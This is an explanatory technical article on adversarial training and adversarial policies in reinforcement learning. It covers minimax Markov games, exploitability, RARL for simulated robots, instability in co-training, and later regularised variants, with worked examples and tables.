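# Adversarial policies and zero-sum adversarial training in reinforcement learning: what each is for and how they differ

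## Two uses of an adversary in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Researchers have trained simulated robots, driving systems, Go programs and language models this way. An agent that scores well in training may still fail when conditions change or when someone tries to make it fail. One response is to build an adversary, which is a second learner or a search procedure rewarded for making the agent do badly or break a safety rule.

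Engineers build adversaries either to make an agent more robust or to find its failures. Zero-sum adversarial training serves the first purpose. The agent learns its task while the adversary learns to lower the agent's reward, and the engineer keeps the trained agent. For the second purpose, the adversary searches for situations in which an agent crashes, loses or breaks a rule. The engineer may use these findings to repair the agent, add a safety filter (a layer that replaces the agent's chosen action when it looks too dangerous) or decide not to deploy the agent at all. The two uses share most of their mathematics, which is a large part of why people confuse them.

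### The game and its guaranteed value

The usual model of a single learner is the Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) gives it five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that fixes the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At each step the agent observes the state, takes an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to its next state. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$ A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action in each state. The choice may be random, with set probabilities. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to raise the expected return.

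With a second decision-maker the model becomes a Markov game, in which the next state and the rewards depend on what both players do. Lloyd Shapley defined these games in 1953, under the name of stochastic games, and proved that they have an equilibrium in policies that do not change over time, as Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, recount. In the zero-sum version one player's reward is always the negative of the other's. Write $V(\mu, \nu)$ for the first player's expected return when it follows policy $\mu$ and its opponent follows $\nu$. The first player's objective is then

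$$\max_{\mu} \min_{\nu} V(\mu, \nu).$$

The minimax policy is the policy $\mu$ with the highest return against the opponent that hurts it most, and the return it guarantees is the value of the game. Maximizing over $\mu$ and minimizing over opponents gives the same value in either order, so a player loses nothing by committing to its policy first. The resulting pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing its policy alone.

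*Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Littman, 1994) introduced this objective to reinforcement learning. Littman acknowledged that it favors a cautious policy that can force a draw against anyone over a daring one that wins heavily against some opponents and loses heavily to others. The best policy under this objective may also have to be random. In rock, paper, scissors, playing each move a third of the time guarantees an average score of zero, while any predictable choice loses every round to an opponent who has worked it out.

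### Freezing one player

Suppose one of the two players stops learning. From the other player's side there is no longer a game, because the frozen player reacts to each state according to fixed probabilities, just as wind or friction would. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, write the step out for a victim, a trained agent whose policy $\pi_v$ stays fixed while an adversary trains against it. In state $s$ the adversary picks an action $a_\alpha$, the victim's action $a_v$ comes from $\pi_v(\cdot \mid s)$, and the game's own transition rule $T$ produces the next state. The adversary therefore faces a one-player problem with the transition rule

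$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_v), \qquad a_v \sim \pi_v(\cdot \mid s),$$

and a reward function that absorbs the victim in the same way. Any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can work on that problem. The adversary does not need the victim's network weights, only the chance to play against it many times. Nor is the frozen victim just a convenience for the mathematics: Gleave and colleagues point out that engineers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults.

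A fixed policy is also easier to exploit than one that keeps changing. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker that learned by playing against its own changing policy. A compact network was enough to exploit a fixed checkpoint of Solly.

Littman's experiments contained both uses of an adversary. The game was a toy version of soccer on a four-by-five grid. Littman trained two policies with minimax-Q, an algorithm that puts the max-min objective into each learning step, and two with Q-learning, a standard one-agent method. One policy of each pair trained against a random player and the other against a learner of its own kind. All four then beat a random player in more than 99% of completed games. Next, Littman froze each policy and trained a "challenger" against it. The minimax-Q policies won 35% and 37.5% of games against their challengers, somewhat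 short of the even score that a true minimax policy would have reached. The Q-learning policies won none, because Q-learning searches for predictable policies and every predictable attack in this game has a perfect defence. One of those two policies had trained against a learning opponent throughout, so training with an opponent did not by itself guarantee good performance against a new one.

The challengers measured what is now called exploitability, the gap between the value a policy could have guaranteed and the value it gets against its worst-case opponent. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, note that computing it exactly means searching the whole game tree, which is infeasible in a game as large as Go. They instead train an opponent and measure how badly it beats the policy, which gives a lower bound on exploitability. If the trained opponent wins,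 the weakness is real, but if it fails, the policy may be strong or the opponent may have learned badly.

The bound is looser in some cases than in others. In two small games where Timbers and colleagues could compute the exact answer, their neural-network opponent recovered between 86% and 97% of it. In a larger poker game, it recovered 69% against a strategy that simply calls every bet, even though that strategy is not hard to exploit. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) gives the same caveat about its own exploiter, which scored at least 42% against a copy of the paper's agent for the board game Diplomacy.

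Even an exact exploitability figure can mislead, because a strong chess program with one losing line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. Each loses to its worst opponent. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest also asking how much training an opponent needs to find the weakness.

### Four questions inside one contrast

In *Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani usefully distinguish the two uses. They write that in adversarial training, the agent has to learn its task in a zero-sum game with the adversary. They instead train an adversary to learn which behaviour is unsafe, then build a safety policy that avoids that behaviour. This fairly describes how their method differs from earlier ones, but it combines at least four choices that an engineer can make separately.

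One difference is whether the target learns while the adversary learns. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot and an adversary that pushed it in turns, keeping each one's policy fixed while the other learned. Each turn is therefore a one-agent problem of the kind just described, but the method is co-training because the robot also learns to respond to the adversary. The term "zero-sum" doesn't distinguish the two uses, since the games in which Gleave and colleagues attacked victims with fixed policies were also zero-sum.

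Adversaries also differ in what they are rewarded for. One that makes an agent break safety rules does not necessarily lower the agent's reward. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) measures the two separately, with a reward for the task and a cost for safety violations. In one task, a simulated car earned reward for running fast between two boundaries and incurred cost for crossing them or breaking a speed limit. Without an attack, the trained car averaged a reward of 561 and a cost of 0.16. An attacker that slightly altered the car's observations to maximise the cost raised it to 184. The reward also rose, to 625, because the car earned more by exceeding the speed limit. An engineer watching only the reward would have mistaken the attack for an improvement.

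By contrast, an established attack that pushes the agent's action as far as possible from its normal one reduced reward effectively but generally did not increase safety violations. Liu and colleagues think that an agent doing badly at its task may stay away from the risky regions. In a task where the car had to circle inside a safe zone, this attack caused fewer violations than random noise did. Searching for low reward is therefore a poor way to find accidents, at least when pursuing reward also brings the agent closer to danger.

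Adversaries also differ in what they control. An adversary may apply forces to a robot's body, falsify its observations, control an opponent in the same environment, or choose the agent's own actions. According to the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most published attacks target the agent's observations and environment, and fewer target its rewards or actions. The choice affects what we can conclude from a failure. Gleave and colleagues observe that a pedestrian or another driver can change what a car's camera records only by moving, not by adding noise to chosen pixels. A failure that an opponent causes by moving could therefore happen on a road, while one that requires altered pixels is evidence about how the agent handles faulty sensors or a hacked camera. The adversary of Rahman and colleagues chooses the agent's own actions, so it learns what is dangerous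 in a given environment regardless of the agent's policy, but nothing about the habits of any one policy.

An adversary used for training can also be too strong. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to cross a narrow bridge. If the adversary can fully corrupt the agent's observations or movements on the bridge, crossing becomes virtually impossible and no amount of training will help.

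The last choice is what to do with the output. Pinto's group wanted the robot, and the adversary was a means to it. A challenger like Littman's produces a score. An adversary can also supply training data for a repair or the raw material for a safety filter, and an engineer can decide among these after the adversary has finished training. Four of these works answer the questions quite differently:

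| Work | Does the target learn meanwhile? | What the adversary earns reward for | What it controls | Use of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinto and colleagues | Yes, in turns | Low task reward | Forces on the robot | A sturdier robot policy |
| Gleave and colleagues | No | Winning the game | An opponent's body | Exposing weaknesses, then fine-tuning |
| Liu and colleagues | No in the attacks, yes in later training | Safety cost, or the agent's own reward | Observations | A test, then a safer policy |
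| Rahman and colleagues | No; the task policy trains separately | Safety cost | The agent's own actions | A safety policy and filter |

Researchers use the term "adversarial policy" for both. Gleave and colleagues use it for the policy of an opponent trained to beat a frozen victim, often without being good at the game. Rahman and colleagues use it for a policy that drives the agent into violations. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) applies it to attackers that learn their strategy by interacting with a target, and Schott and colleagues apply it to the adversary that trains alongside Pinto's robot, which is the opposite use. Reserving the term for a policy trained to make a victim fail keeps the two uses distinct. Since other authors may use it more broadly, it helps to check whether the target was frozen before interpreting the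 term.

### A drone in three kinds of weather

An invented example with small numbers shows how much these choices matter. On each flight, a delivery drone chooses to fly Fast or Slow, then meets one of three kinds of weather. In a gust, flying Fast causes a crash. In a headwind, flying Fast doesn't cause a crash, but it drains the battery and the parcel arrives very late, which earns an even lower reward than a crash. Flying Slow never causes a crash.

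| | Calm | Gust | Headwind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | −20 (crash) | −25 (late, no crash) |
| Slow | 6 | 4 | 5 |

In zero-sum training, the adversary picks the weather while the drone learns. The drone's worst result is −25 with Fast and 4 with Slow, so the minimax policy is Slow and the value of the game is 4. Mixing in some Fast flights does not help, since each one lowers the drone's average in a gust. Slow and gust form a Nash equilibrium because the drone's result would fall to −20 if it alone switched to Fast, and would rise to 5 or 6 if the adversary alone switched the weather.

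Suppose we now freeze the drone's policy at Fast and train an adversary against it. An adversary that minimises reward picks the headwind, which puts the exploitability of Fast at 4 − (−25) = 29. An adversary that seeks safety violations picks the gust, because the gust makes the drone crash, while the headwind only makes the parcel late, which breaks no safety rule. An engineer who ran only the reward-minimising search would learn about the late parcels but not the crash.

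The choice between Fast and Slow depends on how often each kind of weather occurs, and neither adversary provides that information. If gusts come on 1% of flights and the rest are calm, Fast averages 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.70 per flight, and Slow averages 5.98. Choosing Slow for its guarantee therefore lowers the average reward by 3.72 per flight. Slow has the higher average only when gusts come on more than one flight in seven, where 10 − 30*p* equals 6 − 2*p*. But at a 1% gust rate, Fast crashes once in a hundred flights, and few operators would accept that, even with the higher average reward.

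The violation-seeking adversary's results suggest a remedy that sacrifices less performance, which is to fly Fast and slow down whenever the drone detects a gust. With perfect detection, this averages 9.94 and removes the crashes. But the drone crashes whenever the detector misses a gust, and if the detector raises false alarms on more than about 6% of calm flights, the average drops below that of plain Fast.

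The rule also doesn't help with headwinds, so the worst case is still −25 and the exploitability is still 29. If headwinds occurred on more than about 12% of flights and gusts stayed at 1%, Slow would have the better average.

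## Robots trained against an adversary that pushes them

Pinto and colleagues gave their adversary more freedom than the drone's, which could only choose among three kinds of weather. While a simulated robot learned to move, the adversary could push it at every time step, in whatever direction did the most harm, with any force up to a limit. They called the method robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL). Much of the later work on co-training a robot controller with a neural-network adversary builds on it, and engineers still use the basic scheme. For example, *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) applies it to small unmanned aircraft.

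Training on a physical robot is slow, expensive and dangerous, so engineers often train in a simulator, whose friction and masses never quite match the real ones. Conditions can also change after training, such as when a robot that learned to walk on carpet has to walk on ice. An engineer could vary friction and mass during training, but Pinto and colleagues argued that nobody can list every way the real world might differ. They proposed representing all of these differences as forces on the robot.

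### How a wrong mass becomes a push

Treating the unknown as an opponent is an old idea in control theory, the engineering of controllers for machines. Başar and Bernhard (2008) recount in *A General Introduction to Minimax (H∞-Optimal) Designs* that researchers in the 1960s were already using game theory to look for controllers that do best under the worst possible disturbances or parameter changes. The theory of continuous-time games was then too new to give them general methods. H-infinity control, which Pinto and colleagues name as their inspiration, later became the main worst-case approach. It limits the worst-case gain, the largest ratio of an error's size to the size of the disturbance that caused it. George Zames laid its foundations, according to IEEE's *H infinity control*.

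Morimoto and Doya, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, brought this approach to learning agents, first in a conference paper in 2000 and then in a journal article in 2005. In their main test, a motor had to swing a pendulum up and balance it. The pendulum also makes it easy to see why a modelling error can count as a force. Let $\theta$ be its angle from upright. The simulated pendulum obeys

$$m l^2 \ddot\theta = -\mu\dot\theta + m g l \sin\theta + T + w,$$

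where $m$ is the mass, $l$ the length, $g$ the acceleration of gravity, $\mu$ the friction, $T$ the motor's torque and $w$ an outside push. Now suppose that the real pendulum has mass $m'$ and friction $\mu'$. Some algebra shows that the simulated pendulum moves exactly like the real one if it receives the push

$$w = -\left(1 - \frac{m}{m'}\right) T - \left(\frac{m}{m'}\mu' - \mu\right)\dot\theta.$$

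Morimoto and Doya trained their controller on a pendulum of 1 kg with friction 0.01, then tested it on one of 3 kg with friction 0.3. The push is then $-0.67\,T - 0.09\,\dot\theta$, so the heavier pendulum behaves like the original with an opponent that cancels two-thirds of the motor's torque and adds a little drag.

Random pushes would almost never do that, because they don't depend on what the motor is doing. Morimoto and Doya argue more generally that modelling errors can produce strongly correlated disturbances, so the usual assumption of random noise may fail. They therefore trained a "disturber" alongside the controller. This controller could swing up the heavier pendulum, which a standard one could not, but the standard controller needed fewer swings on the original pendulum. Morimoto and Atkeson (2002) then used a minimax method to design a controller for a simulated two-legged robot,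 which kept walking under disturbances that made standard controllers fail.

Treating parameter errors as forces does not automatically guarantee performance. De Souza, Shaked and Fu (1995) pointed out in *Robust H∞ Tracking* that the standard H-infinity solution is reasonably robust but does not guarantee a set level of performance when the machine's parameters can lie anywhere in a range. They got a guarantee by adding artificial disturbances where the unknown parameters enter the equations, then solving the new game. If that game has a solution, the controller meets its target for every parameter value in the range. The proof needs linear equations and a known bound on the parameter errors. A hopping robot has no such equations, and Pinto and colleagues only hypothesize that robustness to disturbances will carry over to changed conditions.

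### Taking turns

RARL starts with two randomly initialised neural networks, one for the protagonist and one for the adversary. Training then repeats two steps:

1. Hold the adversary's policy fixed. Run the simulator with both policies acting on the robot, and use the recorded states, protagonist actions and rewards to improve the protagonist. Do this for a set number of updates.
2. Hold the protagonist's policy fixed. Run the simulator again and improve the adversary, whose reward at each step is the negative of the protagonist's. Do this for a set number of updates too.

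Both players observe the same state and act simultaneously. The procedure avoids solving the game exactly, which would take time exponential in the number of possible actions. But it is not guaranteed to reach the minimax policy, and *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) cites later findings that it can be unstable even in simple linear problems.

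The adversary has to keep learning because the protagonist could otherwise overfit to it. If an adversary always pushed a one-legged robot backwards on landing, the robot could learn to lean forwards at that moment, which would make it easy to topple from behind. An adversary that kept learning would find the push from behind, and the robot would then have to cope with that too. Pinto and colleagues compare this to hard-example mining, in which a classifier trains on the examples that are hardest for it to classify.

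They also chose where the adversary could push. With unlimited options, it might have more possible disturbances than the robot has actions, and training would then sample the combinations too sparsely. They used their knowledge of each robot to aim the adversary at weak points, such as a walker's feet. A simulated adversary could also do things no real opponent can, such as suddenly changing the friction of the floor, but in these experiments it only applied forces.

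The limit on the force determines how pessimistic the training is. At zero, RARL reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning. Pinto and colleagues relate higher limits to a risk measure called conditional value at risk, which is the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases:

$$\rho_{RC} = \mathbb{E}\left[\rho \mid \rho \le Q_\alpha(\rho)\right].$$

Here $\rho$ is the return under one possible version of the environment, and $Q_\alpha(\rho)$ is the return that a fraction $\alpha$ of versions fall below. A stronger adversary corresponds loosely to a smaller $\alpha$, but no formula converts a force in newtons into a fraction of cases. In practice, engineers tune the limit on the adversary's force. *UACER* (2025), a later method of the same kind, still sets a separate maximum force for each task to prevent the policy from collapsing.

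H-infinity control lets the opponent push as hard as it likes but penalises every push. In Morimoto and Doya's notation, the opponent gains the squared error $z^2$ and loses $\gamma^2 w^2$, where $w$ is the disturbance, added up over time. If the opponent's total can never be positive, the total squared error is at most $\gamma^2$ times the total squared disturbance, however large the disturbance is. RARL's adversary can push without penalty up to a fixed limit, so the protagonist never trains against anything stronger. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) moves back towards the H-infinity approach by training on the ratio of accumulated cost to accumulated squared disturbance.

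### Scores without any pushing

Pinto and colleagues tested RARL on five tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They added a sixth task, with a four-legged robot called Ant, in the version published at a conference later in 2017. Their baseline was trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. RARL used TRPO for both of its players, so the adversary was the main difference between the methods. For each task, they trained 50 policies per method from different random seeds. Both methods ran for the same number of iterations, although RARL needed extra simulation to train its adversary.

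The table shows the average reward, with one standard deviation, of the best policy from each method when nothing pushed the robot.

| Task | Where the adversary pushed in training | TRPO | RARL | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum (a pole on a cart) | Centre of the pole | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 | 0 |
| HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner) | Torso and both feet | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 | +6.9% |
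| Swimmer (three links in a fluid) | Centre of the body | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 | −1.1% |
| Hopper (one leg) | Foot | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 | −0.7% |
| Walker2d (two legs) | Both feet | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 | +8.0% |
| Ant (four legs) | All four feet | 5299 ± 91 | 5482 ± 28 | +3.5% |

According to the paper's abstract, RARL outperforms the baseline even without the adversary. Averaged over all 50 runs, this held in each of the four tasks plotted (HalfCheetah, Swimmer, Hopper and Walker2d), but on Swimmer and Hopper the best RARL policy was slightly worse than the best baseline policy. Many training runs on such tasks never produce a stable gait, so a method that improves some of the bad runs can raise the average without improving the best one. Consistent with this, results on Hopper varied much less between runs with RARL.

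The losses are small. The standard deviations describe how much one selected policy's reward varies, so we can't use them to tell whether another 50 seeds would reverse the order.

The gains on HalfCheetah and Walker2d mean that the TRPO baseline must have stopped short of the best policy for undisturbed running. If it had found that policy, no other could have beaten it there, and a cautious one would probably have done worse, as Slow did in the drone example. On these tasks the adversary seems to have helped the learning process, a benefit that is different from robustness and might disappear with a better learning algorithm.

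### Changed mass and friction

To test the premise, Pinto and colleagues trained every policy at the simulator's default mass and friction and changed these values only for testing. HalfCheetah's torso, for example, had a mass of 6.36 in training and from about 3 to 8 in the tests. RARL's policies were more robust to changed masses than the baseline's. When friction moved away from its training value, the baseline's reward fell significantly and RARL's fell less. When they changed both at once for HalfCheetah and Hopper, RARL earned much more reward in most combinations. They left out Swimmer because neither change affects it much.

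The friction tests are closer to the training conditions than the mass tests are. Friction acts on Hopper's foot, where its adversary pushed, so the adversary could imitate a slippery floor. A heavier torso is equivalent to an extra force on the torso, where the adversary could not push. If the policy still did better with a changed torso, it had presumably learned a generally steadier way of hopping, since it could not have trained against that force. The mass tests are therefore stronger evidence that the training generalises, although the theory explains them less well.

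### A fresh adversary for the finished robot

Pinto and colleagues also used adversaries to test finished policies, as Littman had done with challengers. They froze each policy, from RARL and from the baseline, and trained a new adversary to push the robot it controlled. RARL's policies earned more reward than the baseline's under these attacks.

The same study therefore uses one adversary to train the robot and a fresh one to measure the result. The adversary from co-training would have been a poor substitute because it had trained mostly against earlier versions of the robot, and the baseline policies had been trained without an adversary.

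Pinto and colleagues acknowledge that this test favored RARL, because its policies had trained against similar adversaries. Like any trained opponent, the test's adversary may also miss the most damaging pushes.

Pinto and colleagues also looked at the forces their adversaries learned to apply, but only to check that the behaviour made sense to people. When the cart stood still and the pole was already tilting, the adversary pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel. The cart then had to speed up even more to keep the pole from falling, and risked running out of bounds. Pushing against the motion would have worked less well, because the cart could have slowed down. With Hopper, the adversary held the robot back while it was in the air, and pushed it upward on the ground to reduce the foot's grip.

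### Disturbances the adversary could not produce

None of these tests shows that a RARL policy is safe against disturbances outside the adversary's allowed set. The adversary never falsified the robot's observations, so the robot never trained with a faulty sensor. A delay between the robot's decision and its movement is equivalent to a push at the joints, by the same algebra as for the pendulum, but that push can equal or exceed the motor's own torque. The adversary could not push at the joints, and its force limit might have ruled out a push that large. Pinto and colleagues ran all their tests in simulation and measured reward, but did not separately count falls or other safety violations.

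More recent tests suggest how much such gaps matter. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) reimplemented 17 methods for robust reinforcement learning, including RARL with forces of up to 5 newtons at the original contact points on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. They trained most of the policies under normal conditions or with each method's own disturbances, then froze them and applied a common set of changes. Methods designed for one kind of change were not reliably the best at handling it. For a test on Hopper, Chen and colleagues picked the strongest methods in their library, a group that did not include RARL, and delays still reduced the locomotion score by about two-thirds.

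Domain randomisation was the best method for handling changes in the robot's physics, the kind RARL targets. It varies physical parameters at random during training, much like the approach Pinto and colleagues had set aside because nobody can list every parameter. On the three walking and running robots, Chen and colleagues varied only gravity, body shape and motor strength, each by up to 10%.

The comparison does not settle whether domain randomisation or RARL is the better idea, because they used different learning algorithms. The winning version of domain randomisation used an algorithm called SAC, while RARL used PPO or TRPO, and methods of SAC's type generally scored higher on locomotion in these tests. The 2017 scores are even less useful as a guide to current methods, because RARL was compared only with a TRPO baseline. Chen and colleagues use SAC and PPO as their standard online baselines,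 and their library includes TRPO only as the base for one version of RARL.

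## What co-training costs in performance and stability

Pinto and colleagues' best policies lost at most about 1% of ordinary reward on their six tasks. Later experiments have often found larger losses. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023) reports that RARL scored 5.7% lower across 15 simulated tasks than the same learning algorithm without an adversary. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) reports that ordinary reward fell by 32% to 72% when robots trained against an adversary that altered their observations.

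Three problems can cause such losses. The two players' policies may keep changing without settling. The adversary may be so strong, or learn so fast, that the protagonist has nothing to learn from. Even if training works perfectly, the minimax policy may earn less reward under normal conditions because it guards against events that rarely happen.

### Players that never settle

A game with two numbers is enough to show the first problem. The protagonist controls $x$, the adversary controls $y$, and the protagonist's reward is $f(x,y) = xy$. The equilibrium is $x = y = 0$, where neither player can gain by moving alone. Suppose both players learn by gradient steps of size 0.1, each moving its own number in the direction that helps it:

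$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.1\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - 0.1\,x_t.$$

Each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium, $x^2 + y^2$, by exactly 1.01. Players that start at distance 1 are therefore about 1.64 away after 100 steps. Smaller steps slow this drift but don't reverse it.

In RARL the players take turns updating, so the adversary responds to $x_{t+1}$ instead of $x_t$. This stops the outward drift, but the players then circle the equilibrium about once every 63 steps without getting closer. If an engineer keeps the latest protagonist, its policy therefore depends on where in the circle training stopped.

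The average of the positions approaches the equilibrium in this game. Neural fictitious self-play similarly trains each player against a network that imitates the opponent's average past behaviour. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2019) tried this method alongside RARL on a simulated car.

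Real training problems are more complicated than $xy$, but RARL can fail on simple control problems too. In 2020, Zhang, Hu and Başar studied it in linear-quadratic control, where the next state is a linear function of the current state and both players' actions, and the costs are quadratic. As Reddi and colleagues recount, RARL's alternating updates could produce a controller that destabilised the system, unless training started from one that was already stable against the adversary.

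A one-dimensional example shows why the starting point matters. Let $x$ be a machine's error, $u$ the controller's correction and $w$ the adversary's push, with $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t$. At each step, the controller receives a penalty of $x^2 + u^2$. The adversary receives a reward of the same size, minus a penalty of $4w^2$ for pushing, as in H-infinity control.

A controller that corrects half the error, $u = -0.5x$, works well without a disturbance. But if the adversary pushes with $w = 0.51x$, the error grows by 1% at every step. The adversary receives a reward of $1.25x^2$ per step and a penalty of only $1.04x^2$, so its total reward has no upper limit. Against a controller that corrects the whole error, $u = -x$, the adversary's best reply is not to push at all. A good controller therefore exists, but an adversary trained fully against the first controller would make the error grow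 without limit before the controller could improve.

Control theory can rule out this kind of failure if engineers know a bound on how the real machine can differ from their model, information that Pinto and colleagues assumed they would not have. *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees within Neural Network Policies* (Donti, Roderick and colleagues, 2020) compared RARL with provably robust controllers. Under worst-case disturbances, the RARL policies became unstable or performed badly, while the provably robust controllers stayed stable. Some of those controllers were also neural networks, with an extra layer that moves each chosen action to the nearest one that satisfies a stability condition.

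### An adversary that wins too early

*Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Huang, Xu et al., 2022) gives a clear example of the second problem. The protagonist drove a simulated car that had to merge onto a highway before its ramp ended, while the adversary controlled how aggressively another car accelerated. In the zero-sum version, the adversary made three updates for every one the protagonist made. After about 20 iterations, the adversary had learned to block the lane, which made merging impossible. The protagonist's reward fell to the lowest possible value and stayed there, and its final policy drove the car into the end of the ramp.

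A minimax policy would not have helped here, since every policy fails when the lane is blocked. The task needed a different adversary.

Ma and colleagues describe less extreme versions of the same problem. Their car had to keep or change lanes on an empty road while an adversary added errors to its acceleration and steering. With a zero-sum adversary, some protagonists became too cautious, and others failed early and never recovered. In other runs the adversary always used the largest disturbance, so the protagonist overfitted to it and coped poorly with different ones.

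They made the adversary partly cooperative by changing its reward from $-r_1$ to

$$r_2 = -r_1 + r_c,$$

where $r_1$ is the protagonist's reward and $r_c$ is a bonus for keeping the disturbance below its limit. Early in training, a weak protagonist does badly whatever the adversary does, so the adversary may as well collect the bonus. Once the protagonist can handle weak disturbances, the adversary has to give up some of the bonus to do any damage. The resulting policy drove more efficiently and had fewer collisions than one from ordinary reinforcement learning. The right size of bonus depends on the task, and Ma and colleagues chose theirs by trying several values.

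#### Rewarding only avoidable failures

Huang and colleagues instead gave the adversary credit for keeping the task solvable. They added a third learner, the oracle, which trains in whatever environment the adversary has created and estimates the best return anyone could get there. Let $R$ be the protagonist's expected return and $V^*$ the oracle's. The adversary then maximises

$$-\alpha R + (1 - \alpha)V^*.$$

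With $\alpha = 1$, the adversary is zero-sum. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it maximises half the protagonist's regret, which is the gap between the best possible return and the protagonist's actual return. Blocking the highway then gains the adversary nothing, because the oracle can't merge either.

Huang and colleagues also changed how the protagonist learns. An ordinary gradient step treats the adversary as fixed. They instead make the protagonist the leader in a Stackelberg game, where it commits first and the adversary responds, so its gradient step includes an extra term for how the adversary will react. They argue that this matches practice, since an engineer chooses a policy before it is tested in the real world. In a zero-sum game that both players can solve exactly, moving first is no disadvantage. With neural networks, the order can matter, because the best result a gradient method can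 find may depend on who commits first.

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the car learned to merge and then move directly to the far lane, away from the other car. It handled different levels of aggressiveness much better than either the zero-sum policy or one trained without an adversary. In a second task, a simulated lunar lander had to cope with delayed controls. Values of 0.4 and 0.5 for $\alpha$ worked well, 0.6 and 1 made the lander too cautious, and 0 gave little robustness. The narrow range of good values is a practical drawback, although Huang and colleagues' method for adjusting $\alpha$ automatically did about as well as the best fixed values.

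Some of the benefit came from the leader's learning rule. Results varied much more when $\alpha$ stayed at 0.5 but the leader used ordinary gradient steps. But the rule needs second derivatives, and the computation they require grows with the square of the number of policy parameters. The experiments used small networks.

#### Starting with a clumsy adversary

In quantal adversarial reinforcement learning (QARL), Reddi and colleagues kept the zero-sum reward but made the adversary act at random early in training. Each player receives a bonus for the entropy of its policy, a measure of how random the policy is. The protagonist maximises $V + \beta H_\mu$ and the adversary maximises $-V + \alpha H_\nu$, where $V$ is the protagonist's return, $H_\mu$ and $H_\nu$ are the two entropies, and $\beta$ and $\alpha$ set the size of each bonus. When $\alpha$ is very large, the adversary's bonus outweighs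 the return, so it acts at random. As $\alpha$ falls towards zero, it becomes an ordinary RARL adversary. QARL lowers $\alpha$ only as far as it can while keeping the protagonist's return above a threshold set for each task.

The extra terms can also help with the first problem. In the $xy$ game, a small penalty for moving away from zero, $0.05x^2$ for the protagonist and $0.05y^2$ for the adversary, has a similar effect. The same 100 simultaneous steps then take the players from distance 1 to about 0.61, instead of 1.64. The penalty doesn't move the equilibrium in that game, but in general entropy terms do, which is one reason to reduce them as training goes on.

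Reddi and colleagues compared SAC, the standard learning algorithm, with several methods built on it. They scored robustness in tests that changed mass, friction and similar properties, without an adversary.

| Method | What changes during training | Performance against SAC | Robustness against SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | Nothing; full adversary throughout | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| MixedNE-LD | Random noise in the learning steps, to escape poor solutions | −16.6% | +20.0% |
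| CAT | Force limit rises on a fixed schedule | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force Curriculum | Force limit rises as the protagonist improves | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | Adversary becomes less random as the protagonist improves | +4.2% | +48.7% |

The QARL paper says the other methods lose nominal performance, although the first performance scores it plots come from tests against a newly trained adversary. The table suggests that a clumsy adversary is a better early opponent than a weak one. Force Curriculum, which starts with a weak adversary, used the same kind of automatic schedule as QARL but ended up less robust than SAC alone.

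In another test, a four-legged robot had to cross a maze while the adversary blew wind at it. RARL settled on a poor policy. The robot trained with QARL learned to anchor one leg and walk with the others, and it could resist winds four times as strong as those in training.

#### Making large pushes expensive

*Taming the Adversary* describes a method called CoDRA, which has the adversary maximise the ratio

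$$J = \frac{J_1}{J_2},$$

where $J_1$ is the accumulated cost to the controller and $J_2$ is the accumulated squared disturbance. A push that doubles the squared disturbance is worthwhile only if it more than doubles the cost. The direction of the controller's own updates stays the same, so any benefit has to come from the different disturbances it meets in training.

The results depended heavily on the task. With two poles balanced end to end on a cart, CoDRA had an average cost of 0.08 without a push, about a thirtieth of the cost for the same algorithm without an adversary. Under a constant force of 4, the poles fell in 8% of episodes with CoDRA and in 54% to 100% with the main baselines, which included RARL. With a single pole, CoDRA's cost without a push was 1.91, compared with 0.61 for the algorithm without an adversary and 0.59 for RARL, but the difference from RARL was not statistically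 significant because the 20 runs varied so much.

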